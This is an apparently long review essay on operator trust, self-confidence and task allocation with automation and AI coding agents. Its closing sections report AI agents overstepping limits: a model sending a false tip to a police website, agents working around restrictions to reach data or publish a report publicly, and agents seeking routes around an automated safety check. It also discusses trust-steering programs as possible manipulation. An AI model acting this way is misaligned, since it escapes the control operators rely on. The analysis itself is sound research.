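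Explanations can even make people worse at resisting errors. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched correctly more often when explanations included similar examples than when they only highlighted features. But people who saw examples were less likely to keep a correct answer than people who saw no explanation. This may be a good trade when the machine is usually right, but it is a poor one if the operator's main job is to catch the machine's rare failures. Similarly, in a meta-analysis that Short describes, transparency reduced errors by about 1.0 standard deviation in routine use but by only 0.4 when the automation failed.

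Telling people about a machine's limits should help more with Itoh's second and third kinds of overtrust, because those come from not knowing the limits. Designers have proposed dashboards that show how close a cruise control is to its maximum braking. Itoh thinks this could stop drivers from expecting too much braking, but is unsure whether any display can correct a misunderstanding of what the system is for, or whether that takes training. The simulator experiment did not test either remedy.

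The study offers some evidence on learning from failures. After a crash or near miss, drivers braked earlier for at least the next several trials. The three who had crashed when the car ahead braked hard also braked early when they later met stationary traffic. The one driver who hit that traffic had not had a crash or near miss before. Seeing failures may therefore protect people even against kinds of failure they have not seen. But drivers also braked earlier when the car ahead slowed at 0.2 g, which the system could have handled. They had become more cautious in general and may not have learned where the system's limit was.

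Feedback on their own accuracy helps people judge when to rely on themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues that an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on automation appropriately, and calibrating self-confidence modestly improved results in Ma and colleagues' experiment. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, feedback helped only the people with the better aid. Feedback is not sufficient, though, because Bartlett and McCarley's participants received it after every image and still did worse than the aid. Adding a running score with points for each answer made no clear difference.

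None of these remedies has reliably made people much better at rejecting wrong advice. If the machine is clearly better on average and its errors have no visible pattern, asking operators to override less would probably raise accuracy more than any display.

### Overrides that cost accuracy

An organisation may still want its operators to override automation sometimes, even if this produces more errors. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that reliance can be judged ethically as well as by performance, since people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty of oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation. In those cases, it is useful to compare a person using automation with a person working alone, and the person using automation usually performs better.

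One argument for overriding is that someone should answer for the decision. A patient may prefer a doctor who can give reasons for a diagnosis, and will act on them against the machine's advice, over one who always passes that advice on. If the doctor resembles the operator who overrides half of all disagreements, this leads to 2.5 extra mistakes in every 100 cases. Some patients might accept that, but those who are misdiagnosed as a result would have strong grounds to object.

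Accountability does not obviously require many overrides, however. A doctor who examines a scan, considers the machine's answer and accepts it can also explain that decision and take responsibility for it. But accountability does require some ability to tell when the machine is wrong. Without that ability, the doctor takes the blame for errors they could not detect, and the patient is no safer.

One argument for overriding is that operators who never work a case themselves will lose the skill to take over when the machine fails. Suppose that operators who override the machine in half of their disagreements with it remain 80% accurate on their own, while those who always defer decline to 60% (an invented figure). Overriding loses 2.5 right answers per 100 cases while the machine works and saves 20 per 100 when it is unavailable, so it is worthwhile only if the machine is unavailable for more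 than about one case in nine. If mistakes during a breakdown are ten times as harmful, as they might be in a plant that is already in trouble, the threshold falls to one case in 81.

The real decline in skill could be much larger or smaller than this. People in the fractions experiment did worse after only minutes with an AI assistant, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments in their 2026 update do not establish how working with AI affects skills over the long term.

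Operators could also stay in practice without losing accuracy by answering some cases before seeing the machine's answer, then accepting its answer whenever they disagree and have no specific reason to think it wrong. This would take time, but they could use the record of their first answers to check how often their overrides are right.

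## Using the operator's state to allocate tasks

Operators often choose badly between their own judgement and a machine's, and no display or training has reliably corrected this. Another approach is to change who makes the choice. The designer can allocate tasks in advance, or the operator or the machine can allocate them during the work. Each arrangement places different demands on the operator.

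| Who allocates | Trust | Self-confidence | Motivation to cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The designer, in advance | Enough to use the machine's work without redoing it | Enough to take over if the machine fails | To do whatever tasks are left, including monitoring |
| The operator, during work | Accurate for the case at hand | Accurate for the case at hand | To spend attention on dividing the work |
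| The machine, during work | Enough to leave the machine's tasks alone | Enough to accept the tasks that the machine passes on | To do work that the operator did not choose |

Designers have tended to automate what they can and leave people to monitor the automation. *Augmented cognition requires a psychologically sound human role* questions, as Fitts and colleagues did, whether people make good monitors, and argues that they need an active part in the work. Designers might also ask which tasks people want to keep. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019) proposes four degrees of delegation, from no AI help to full automation. It predicts that people will delegate tasks they find difficult more readily than tasks they are highly invested in.

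When the machine allocates tasks, operators do not have to decide, but they may resent it. Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Task delegation from AI to humans* that allocation by the machine creates new tensions and requires special mechanisms to manage them. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), an experiment with 287 people, participants preferred AI partners that tended to defer to them and let them contribute meaningfully. People may therefore dislike working with an AI that takes every task it does better than they do.

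### People delegating to AI and AI delegating to people

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, found that an AI was much better at delegating to people than people were at delegating to the AI. An earlier version, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), describes the experiments in detail. In one of them, 449 people each sorted 100 pictures of animals and everyday objects, with ten possible answers per picture. Some worked alone. Others could delegate any picture to an image classifier. They knew its overall accuracy but did not see its answers. In a third condition, the classifier delegated the pictures on which its confidence score was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and sorted the rest itself.

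| Arrangement | Pictures sorted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People delegating to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI delegating to people | 87.0% |
| Every picture that either could get right | 89.9% |

People who could delegate to the AI did not do significantly better than people working alone, and they did worse than the AI alone. When the AI delegated to people, only three of the 146 human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone, so even people who were poor at the task usually helped.

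However, the delegation was simulated. People in that condition sorted all 100 pictures without knowing about it, and the researchers worked out afterwards which answers would have counted. Nobody could refuse a delegated picture or resent being given only the ones the AI found hard, so the 87% measures how well the rule works when people go along with it.

In a second experiment, 453 people also rated how certain they were about each picture, from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked, a second was advised to delegate whenever they were less than fully certain, and for a third the program applied this rule automatically. Accuracy was 2.7 percentage points higher with the automatic rule than with free choice, but not significantly higher than when the AI worked alone. The advised group mostly followed the advice. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people delegated badly because they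 misjudged their own ability rather than because they disliked AI.

That is probably not the whole explanation. People's ratings were informative, since those in the free-choice group were right about 87% of the pictures they kept and rated 4, but only 43% of those they kept and rated 1. If a rating of 4 meant much the same in the automatic group, the AI must have done worse than its usual 77% on the pictures it received, presumably because people and the AI found some of the same pictures hard. With such coarse ratings, people would have needed some idea of the AI's weak points as well as their own.

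Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested delegation by an AI that had learned where people tend to succeed. The model estimated its own and a person's chances of classifying a distorted picture correctly, then gave the picture to whichever of them was more likely to be right. The researchers assigned 196 people to three groups, with 20 pictures to classify per person.

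| | AI chose the pictures, and people knew | AI chose the pictures, and people did not know | Random pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

Together, the people and the AI were right 80.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. The AI would have been right on only 60% of the pictures it delegated to people. These figures imply that it delegated about one picture in six.

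Hemmer and colleagues attribute the gains in accuracy and satisfaction to greater self-confidence. But the AI had picked pictures that people were likely to get right, and easier pictures would raise accuracy, satisfaction and confidence together. The researchers also measured confidence only after the task, so it may have resulted from doing well. Such confidence could mislead an operator if the AI broke down, because someone used to getting 84% of selected pictures right would then face every picture, including the kind that people get wrong.

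Knowing that the AI had chosen their pictures made almost no difference to people. This is encouraging for letting machines allocate tasks, although people have little reason to mind who assigns the work when they are sorting pictures for ten minutes.

### Controllers who departed from the suggested allocation

In *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) studied six professional air traffic controllers from the Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over parts of north-west Europe. These controllers handed whole flights to the automation, whereas those in the SPECTRA and AMANDA experiments handed over conflicts or steps in solving them. At any moment, either the controller or the automation had full control of a flight. This was meant to spare controllers from having to check every proposal the automation made.

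As each flight approached, its colour on the screen suggested whether the controller or the automation should handle it. Each controller received a different set of suggestions. Two sets depended on how much the flight had to climb or descend, and two on which part of the airspace it entered first. Of the last two, one assigned every flight to the controller and the other assigned them all to the automation. The controllers could change the allocation at any time during the 90-minute session.

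Almost all the controllers departed from the suggestions. One was advised to keep every flight manual but delegated about 80% of flight time to the automation, while another was advised to automate every flight and delegated 77%. Only one controller made a real effort to comply, after noticing that the suggestions assigned a whole sector to the automation. That controller found it difficult to handle a single manual flight among automated ones.

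The controllers often took flights back because the automation could change only a flight's altitude. A controller who wanted to send an aircraft on a more direct route had to take control, give the instruction and delegate the flight again. Among flights transferred between the controller and the automation, 43% spent less than a minute with the controller. Distrust does not explain these takeovers very well, since the controllers left the automation in charge for 77% of flight time overall. They had little trust in it after a ten-minute training session, but largely gained trust as they watched it work.

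The controllers also judged each flight by the traffic around it, which the suggestions ignored. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) describes a later experiment that gave the automation more abilities and compared two better-informed allocation schemes. Controllers preferred the scheme based on how flights would interact, which was also slightly more efficient, to a simpler one based on streams of traffic. Much of what looks like resistance to allocation may therefore be reasonable objection to bad allocations.

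### A task taken back halfway

Giving each task to the operator or the automation, whichever does it better, fails if the operator keeps taking tasks back. Even a designer who cares only about results therefore has reason to consider the operator's attitudes.

Suppose the machine succeeds at a task with probability 0.9 and the operator with probability 0.8. If the operator takes the task back midway, the chance of success is only 0.7, because they have to work out what the machine has already done and have less time left. Let p be the probability that the operator takes the task back. Allocating it to the machine is then worth

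0.9 × (1 − p) + 0.7 × p = 0.9 − 0.2p

This is better than manual work only if p is below 0.5. If the operator takes back 60% of tasks, giving a task to the machine is worth 0.78. The designer would then do better to assign it to the operator from the start, even though the machine does the task better when the operator lets it finish.

Trust, self-confidence and motivation matter here because they affect p. Interruptions can have other drawbacks. In an experiment reported in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), participants lost three points for taking control of a drone from the other player.

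The formula assumes that operators take tasks back at random. If they took back exactly the 10% that the machine would have failed, and succeeded at 70% of those, the total would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97. Taking back 10% at random would give 0.88. A designer should therefore check which tasks the operator is taking back before trying to make p as small as possible.

### How algorithms use trust

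Several researchers have written programs that allocate tasks using an estimate of trust, but they do not all mean the same thing by "trust".

Saeidi and Wang (2015), in *Trust and self-confidence based autonomy allocation for robotic systems*, turned the comparison of trust with self-confidence into a switching rule. Williams and colleagues give its central equation, for control of an uncrewed aircraft:

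TSC(k) = a × robot's performance(k) − b × operator's performance(k)

TSC is trust minus self-confidence at step k, and a and b are constants. At every step, the program recalculates this difference from recent measurements of the operator's and robot's performance. It changes the level of autonomy to keep the difference between two thresholds. As an invented example, suppose both constants are 1 and the thresholds are −0.1 and 0.1. An operator flying by hand performs at 0.85 and the robot at 0.80, so the difference is −0.05 and the program leaves the level of autonomy unchanged. If the operator tires and their performance drops to 0.65, the difference rises to 0.15 and the program gives the robot more control. In 2019 Saeidi and Wang published a version that switches between fully manual and fully autonomous control.

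The rule resembles Lee and Moray's but uses performance scores instead of ratings. Saeidi and Wang describe their measures as objective and unbiased. In effect, the program calculates how much the operator ought to trust the robot. That may allocate tasks better than the operator's own feelings would, but it does not predict whether a particular operator will accept the switch.

High trust can also lead to less automation. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) describes a program that lets a person plan a robot's route by hand if they are not overloaded and trust the robot to follow a path between obstacles. When trust is low, the robot keeps to a safer automatic route. The paper's example is a simulation.

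Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' two-way trust model covers a person's trust in a robot and the robot's "trust" in a person, which is an estimated probability of success. Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2021), in *Using Trust for Heterogeneous Human-Robot Team Task Allocation*, explain how to allocate tasks with it. The method describes each task by the capabilities it requires, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and describes the person and the robot by how much of each capability they have. It starts with no information about their capabilities. A success suggests that the person or robot meets the task's requirements and a failure suggests otherwise, so the estimates narrow as results come in. Because the model compares capabilities with requirements, it can make predictions about tasks that neither has tried.

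For each new task, the program gives the job to whoever has the higher expected reward:

Expected reward = probability of success × reward for success − cost of using that party

If success is worth 10 points and failure carries no penalty, a person with a 95% chance of success and a cost of 3 scores 6.5, while a robot with a 90% chance and a cost of 1 scores 8. The robot gets the task even though the person is more likely to succeed.

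Ali and colleagues propose this but report no test with people. In their illustration, the program learns two capabilities from 800 observed tasks, far more than many operators would put up with. Their allocation also leaves out the person's trust in the robot, which they plan to add later, so it would not account for people taking tasks back from the robot. They suggest, though, that the person and the robot negotiate when they disagree.

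### Planning when trust is hidden

A program can also treat trust as a hidden state and infer it from what the operator does. Suppose operators with high trust take back 10% of the machine's tasks and those with low trust take back 60%. The program starts by assigning equal probability to the two states, which gives a 35% chance that the operator will take back a task. With the success rates from the earlier example, giving the machine the next task is worth 0.83.

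The operator then takes that task back. By Bayes' rule, the probability of high trust becomes

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 14%

The program now predicts that the operator will take back 53% of tasks, so giving a task to the machine is worth 0.794, which is 0.006 less than manual work. A program that considered only the next task would therefore give it to the operator. But the operator would then see no new successes by the machine and might never regain trust. A program that plans ahead could accept the small loss and give the machine the task, because each later task would be worth 0.88 if trust recovered. The usual mathematical framework for such planning is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

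In 2018, Chen and colleagues used a model of a person's trust to control a robot that cleared a table while the person watched and could step in. The robot could start with objects that were safe to drop, such as plastic bottles, and leave a wine glass until the person had seen the robot work. The method improved the team's performance in tests with people, both online and with a real robot, but making trust as high as possible did not necessarily improve performance.

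*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) added workload as another hidden state. People in its simulation searched 15 buildings per mission, with a robot advising them whether to wear light or heavy armour. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy, but people wearing light armour lost 20 seconds if they met gunmen. The program's inputs were its own recommendation, whether its last one had been right, and how much information it displayed. It inferred trust from whether people followed the advice, and workload from how long they took to respond, then chose how much information to show next. In tests, people performed better with this program than with an aid that did not adapt. But the person made every decision, so the experiment is stronger evidence for adapting displays than for moving tasks between people and machines.

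Dubois (2020), working with Jérôme Le Ny, applied the same kind of planning to task allocation in *Partage de tâches adaptatif dans une équipe humain-machine*. A person and a machine have to classify a stream of events, and either can handle each one. A program regularly suggests how to divide the events, taking into account that too much work makes the person less accurate and that trust affects how much they use the machine. Its suggestions performed 24% better in the long run than a fixed division of the work, and they kept an advantage when some of the model's assumptions were wrong. These results all come from simulations in which the operator loses and regains trust according to equations the designer chose, so the 24% may be a poor estimate of what a real team would gain.

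### Whether the estimates are good enough

Most of these programs depend on information about the operator that is hard to measure. Akash and colleagues assume that trust affects only whether people follow advice and that workload affects only their response time. This is doubtful, because busy people sometimes use automation more regardless of how much they trust it. In the worked example, one take-back cut the estimated probability of high trust from 50% to 14%, and it would have done so even if the operator had correctly spotted a fault. A program of this kind would also have wrongly lowered its estimate of trust for the Maastricht controllers, who took back flights to give instructions that the automation could not give.

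Newer work has not solved the problem. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, concludes that machines that delegate must consider people's trust, satisfaction and workload, which requires a deeper understanding of how people think. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people who were more comfortable delegating to AI ended a session much more confident in the output (a correlation of 0.68), but the output was no more valid or complete. Even a program that measured this comfort perfectly could not use it to determine whether the work was good.

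Designers can make the fairly strong reply that an allocation program needs p, the chance that the operator will take the task back, but doesn't really need a measure of how the operator feels. The program can estimate p by counting how often the operator has taken back similar tasks, and it can also prompt them for their reasons. For routine work, I suspect such a count would do at least as well as a model of trust.

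 A model is more useful when the task or the machine is new and there is nothing yet to count.

### The cost of switching

Changing the allocation takes the operator's attention, even when the new allocation is better. Suppose a switch raises the chance of success per task from 80% to 83%, but the operator needs time to adjust and succeeds at the first task only 70% of the time. The switch increases the expected number of successes only if it lasts for at least five tasks. A program that reallocates tasks after every small change in trust or workload could easily make performance worse.

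In the Maastricht experiment, workload ratings did not fall as the share of automated flights rose, perhaps because the controllers still issued 51% of all instructions while controlling flights for only 23% of the time. They also paid much less attention to automated flights, although they remained responsible for them. An alert about a conflict between a manual and an automated flight surprised one controller, who had missed the automated aircraft in "a sea of blue aircraft".

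Designers can reduce the number of switches by using thresholds, as Saeidi and Wang do. Similarly, a band around zero in Gao and Lee's model kept simulated operators from constantly changing modes. Designers can also change the allocation only at natural breaks, such as when a flight enters the sector, or have the system suggest a change and let the operator choose when to make it. Suggestions also take attention, but an operator in the middle of a difficult task can ignore them.

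Practice may help people get used to shared control. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021), either the operator or the robot could change who was steering. Operators came to trust and understand the system better over several sessions, though this is not evidence that the switches became less tiring.

### Steering the operator's trust

A program that predicts trust can also be used to try to change it. Akash and colleagues openly describe "influencing human behavior through changes in transparency". A critic could call this manipulation, because the program selects what to show people partly to affect whether they comply. Chen's robot raises a milder concern of the same kind, since handling the safe objects first may lead people to trust it more than they should with a wine glass.

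How serious this is depends on what the program is rewarded for. Suppose the machine succeeds 70% of the time and the operator 80%. A program rewarded for keeping tasks with the machine will try to raise the operator's trust, and each task it keeps there lowers the expected number of successes by 0.1. If the program is rewarded for successes instead, it has no reason to raise trust and should give the tasks to the operator. But if its designers wrongly believe that the machine succeeds 90% of the time, it too will encourage more trust than the machine's performance justifies, and an operator who has learned to comply is less likely to notice.

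Designers can answer that every interface influences trust, even one that never changes, and that they aim to match trust to the machine's real ability. Akash and colleagues say they want to prevent both too much trust and too little. Their program also varies how much information people receive, which is different from giving them false information. This defence is reasonable when the extra detail would only slow people down, but weaker when it would have shown them that the advice was wrong.

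Telling operators what the program estimates about them and how it uses the estimate would answer much of the objection, because they could then correct the estimate or switch the adaptation off. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, people did just as well when they knew that the AI was choosing their work. But the experiment did not involve adjusting anyone's trust, so programs that do this still need to be tested to see whether disclosure makes them less effective. If a method stops working once operators understand it, that is a good reason not to use it.

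## Handing whole tasks to AI agents

Most of the machines in this research do one narrow job, such as running a pump or classifying pictures. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A person can ask one to repair a company's checkout page or write a report on its sales, then leave it to work for minutes or hours. The AI company Anthropic reported that the average user of its coding agent, Claude Code, spent 20 hours a week with it in 2026.

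The operator still decides what to hand over and when to step in, so trust, self-confidence and motivation to cooperate should still matter. But researchers developed these ideas for machines whose work is much easier to define and check than an AI agent's.

### How an agent differs from a pump controller

A pump operator asks for a certain flow and can check on a display whether the pump delivers it. Asking an AI agent to repair a checkout page leaves much more undecided, including which files to change and when to stop. Some developers also told METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that they took on different kinds of work when they had agents. Their trust in the agent and their confidence in themselves may therefore concern different tasks, which makes the two harder to compare.

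Errors are also harder to see. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 66% of respondents had a problem with AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite" (ADTmag, 2026). A flow meter shows when a pump delivers 10% too little, but if code handles ordinary orders correctly and gets some refunds wrong, the error may go unnoticed for weeks.

Finding such errors can take as long as doing the work. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. Briefing an agent takes five minutes, and the agent gets the task right 80% of the time. If checking reveals every failure and the operator then redoes those tasks by hand, the average time per task is

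5 + checking time + 0.2 × 60 = 17 minutes + checking time

Delegating saves time only if the check takes less than 43 minutes. With a 50-minute check, the total is 67 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand. An agent that was right 95% of the time would reduce the total to 58 minutes, but halving the checking time instead would reduce it to 42. The operator can also skip the check and spend only five minutes, but will then pass on a faulty result one time in five.

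Software is one of the easier kinds of agent work to check, because people can run code to see whether it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort, which could make people slower to trust agents in those fields.

Agents also describe their own work, including how sure they are of it, which can be useful. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and in 35% of its stops it offers the user a choice between approaches. This is close to negotiating, which air traffic controllers could not do with their automated assistants. But users still need to check an agent's claim that it has tested everything, and Li and colleagues found that people's self-confidence drifts towards an AI's stated confidence.

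### Confidence and checking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 tasks for which they had used generative AI. For each task, the workers said whether they had thought critically, for example by verifying the AI's facts or checking the tone of an email. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability to do the task.

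In all 936 examples, people had used AI for the task. According to the confidence-trust hypothesis, people with high self-confidence should often have done such tasks without AI. Those who used it anyway seem to have relied on their self-confidence when judging its work. People who were more confident in their ability to evaluate the AI's answers also tended to think more critically.

The survey relies on what people remembered and were willing to report. Self-confident workers may simply like to think of themselves as careful. Workers who trusted the AI may have used it for tasks it does well, in which case checking less was reasonable. Checking could also affect trust, since someone who checks closely and finds mistakes will probably lose confidence in the AI. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the finished work was correct, so their results cannot show that less checking led to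 more errors.

Self-reports can capture thinking that a log of edits would miss. As Lee and colleagues note, a person who uses an AI's text without editing it may have considered it carefully first. The survey also covers real work in many occupations, which laboratory experiments do not. It supports a link between the two kinds of confidence and how much checking people think they do. However, it concerns generative AI tools in general, and some of the tasks were far smaller than those people now give to agents.

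### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Usage logs record what people do, but not why. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy covers a period when Claude Code, by default, asked for approval before each action. Users could instead turn on full auto-approve, which let the agent run without asking. They could also interrupt it during a turn, which lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.

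| | Newer users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one when the request appears, so they rarely need to interrupt, while users who let the agent run have to interrupt to stop it. Interruptions could therefore increase even if trust stayed the same or rose. This would explain why experienced users seem to trust the agent both more and less when both rows are read as measures of trust.

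This explanation is convincing, but it does not show that experienced users monitor the agent well. The Decoder, a news site, stresses that these users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had received enough help. If these proportions hold for experienced users, about three of their nine interruptions per 100 turns gave context or corrections. If the agent went wrong in ten of those 100 turns (an invented figure), users corrected at most about three of the errors while it was working. They may have found others later by testing the result, but the interruption rate does not include those.

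The most experienced users are also unusual. The auto-approve figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent would mostly have stopped long before then. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks that need more correction. Interruptions do not always increase with experience. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

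People seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's public programming interface, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks. An AI model classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Approving every step of a task with hundreds of steps is impractical, but mistakes are also likely to be hardest to find in such tasks.

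Most of this evidence comes from short tasks. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. People could supervise an agent that works all afternoon quite differently.

### Approving without looking

Approving an action is not good evidence of trust either, because people may approve without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. That rate might be about right, since most requests were probably harmless. But when most requests are harmless, people learn to stop paying attention to them, as they do with frequent false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

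The company tested the problem with 1,053 paid testers who worked on code in a test environment. During each session, one request for permission showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The reported totals give this breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
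| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers' refusals would have stopped only six commands that the automated check did not. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which could explain some of the decline.

Anthropic makes the product and was arguing for the automated check. The testers also had little to lose because the code was not theirs, and people may read more carefully when their own work is at risk. Even so, 13.6% is so low that manual approval would need to work several times better in real projects to match the automated check.

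Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented for approval. A plan is easier to understand than a single command, and it is easy to change before the work starts. Professional air traffic controllers likewise negotiated mainly about strategy. The rejection rate suggests that users are willing to review an agent's work when the review gives them a real choice, although the rate alone does not show that they rejected the right plans.

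In August 2026 the company made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. How often people approve actions by hand now depends largely on a default the company chose, so it is an even worse measure of their trust.

### More use and less trust

Stack Overflow surveyed more than 49,000 developers for *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). About 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, but the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%, according to Tech Brew (2025). Only 33% trusted it, and 3% trusted it highly.

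If trust largely determined use, the two should not have moved in opposite directions. One explanation is that people can use AI without relying on it much, as when a developer has an AI write a function and then reads every line. Some people may also have to use AI for work, even if they don't trust it. Average trust could also have fallen because sceptical people began using the tools, even if nobody who already used them changed their mind.

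Job experience seems to have a different effect from experience with an agent. The Decoder reports that 20% of veteran developers highly distrusted AI, while Anthropic's heaviest users gave their agent more freedom. Veterans may find more mistakes because they know what good code looks like, or they may be more confident in their own work and so hold the AI to a higher standard.

The survey provides little evidence about agents in particular, because only about 31% of respondents used them at least monthly. Our World in Data notes that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey, so the sample is not random. The 2026 survey also changed the question about use to include agents, so its figures for use are not directly comparable with those from earlier surveys.

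### Misjudging the effect on one's own work

Developers can also be wrong about how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

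The developers had misjudged what they and the AI could do together. A developer might know exactly how good the AI's code is and how fast they write their own, and still underestimate the time they spend writing instructions, waiting and making corrections.

The slowdown is now out of date, because the tools have changed greatly. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One of them completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

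These refusals are evidence that some developers were motivated to delegate. They turned down $50 an hour because they did not want to work without AI, whereas many people in the experiments on control would give up money to keep a decision. The lower rate probably discouraged some developers too, since METR had paid $150 in the first trial. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so those who were eager to delegate were not necessarily watching it.

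Developers may be better at judging which tasks suit AI than at judging its average effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's own estimates. If the difference is real, it suggests that developers can tell which tasks suit AI, which is more useful for deciding what to delegate than knowing the average effect.

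### Trusting an agent to stay within its instructions

A person can be sure that an agent can do a task and still doubt that it will do only what they asked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In some cases, a model submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and in others, it worked around a restriction to reach data. The company found that the cases had minimal real-world effects.

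Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one of these cases. In July, a model whose job was to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Most of the cases were examples of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which a model that cannot complete a task as given "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

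Greater ability can make this kind of error more likely. In a case from the company's article on auto mode, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked the attempt. A less capable agent might have stopped when the upload failed.

An operator also learns little from a record of completed tasks about whether an agent stays within its instructions. Suppose one task in 50 runs into a restriction and the agent works around one restriction in ten. It then exceeds its instructions in an average of one task in 500, and 82% of operators who give it 100 tasks will have no violations (0.998¹⁰⁰). Some of the others will miss the violation because the agent finished the job. Both groups will probably come to trust the agent more.

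Lee and See distinguish between performance, process and purpose. An agent's completed tasks are evidence of its performance, while staying within instructions has more to do with purpose. Operators hardly needed to think about a pump controller's purpose, because its makers had settled what it was for and it could do little else. An agent has general tools and receives a new purpose with each request, including limits that the operator never mentions. For example, few people who ask an agent to upload a report to an internal drive would think to add that the report must not become public.

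Muir's formula for trust contains a similar distinction, because it multiplies competence by responsibility. Responsibility is a more natural thing to expect of an agent than of a pump. If an operator doubts that an agent will respect limits, evidence of greater competence may be a reason to trust it less. The agent need not have motives for this to be true, since a tendency left over from training to finish tasks whatever the consequences would be enough. The company says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

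Operators need less of this second kind of trust if they limit what the agent can reach. An agent with no access to customer records cannot easily leak them. But in some of the October cases, agents got around a limit. Claude Code's automated check has a related weakness, because an agent that is blocked often looks for another route, which may be safer or may only be one the check does not recognise.

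### Which of the three factors carry over

Trust, self-confidence and motivation to cooperate still apply to AI agents, but a single rating for each factor would combine beliefs and wishes that can differ. Researchers could ask about each belief or wish separately.

| Factor | For a pump controller | For an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | Will it keep the flow steady? | Will it do this task well? Will it stay within my instructions? |
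| Self-confidence | Could I run the pump by hand? | Could I do this task myself? Could I tell if the agent had done it badly? |
| Motivation to cooperate | Am I willing to share the task? | Do I want to hand it over? Am I willing to brief the agent and check its work? |

Trust is the easiest concept to apply to AI agents, because Lee and See's definition already covers whether an agent respects instructions. Researchers mainly need to stop treating trust in an agent's ability as a substitute for trust that it will respect instructions.

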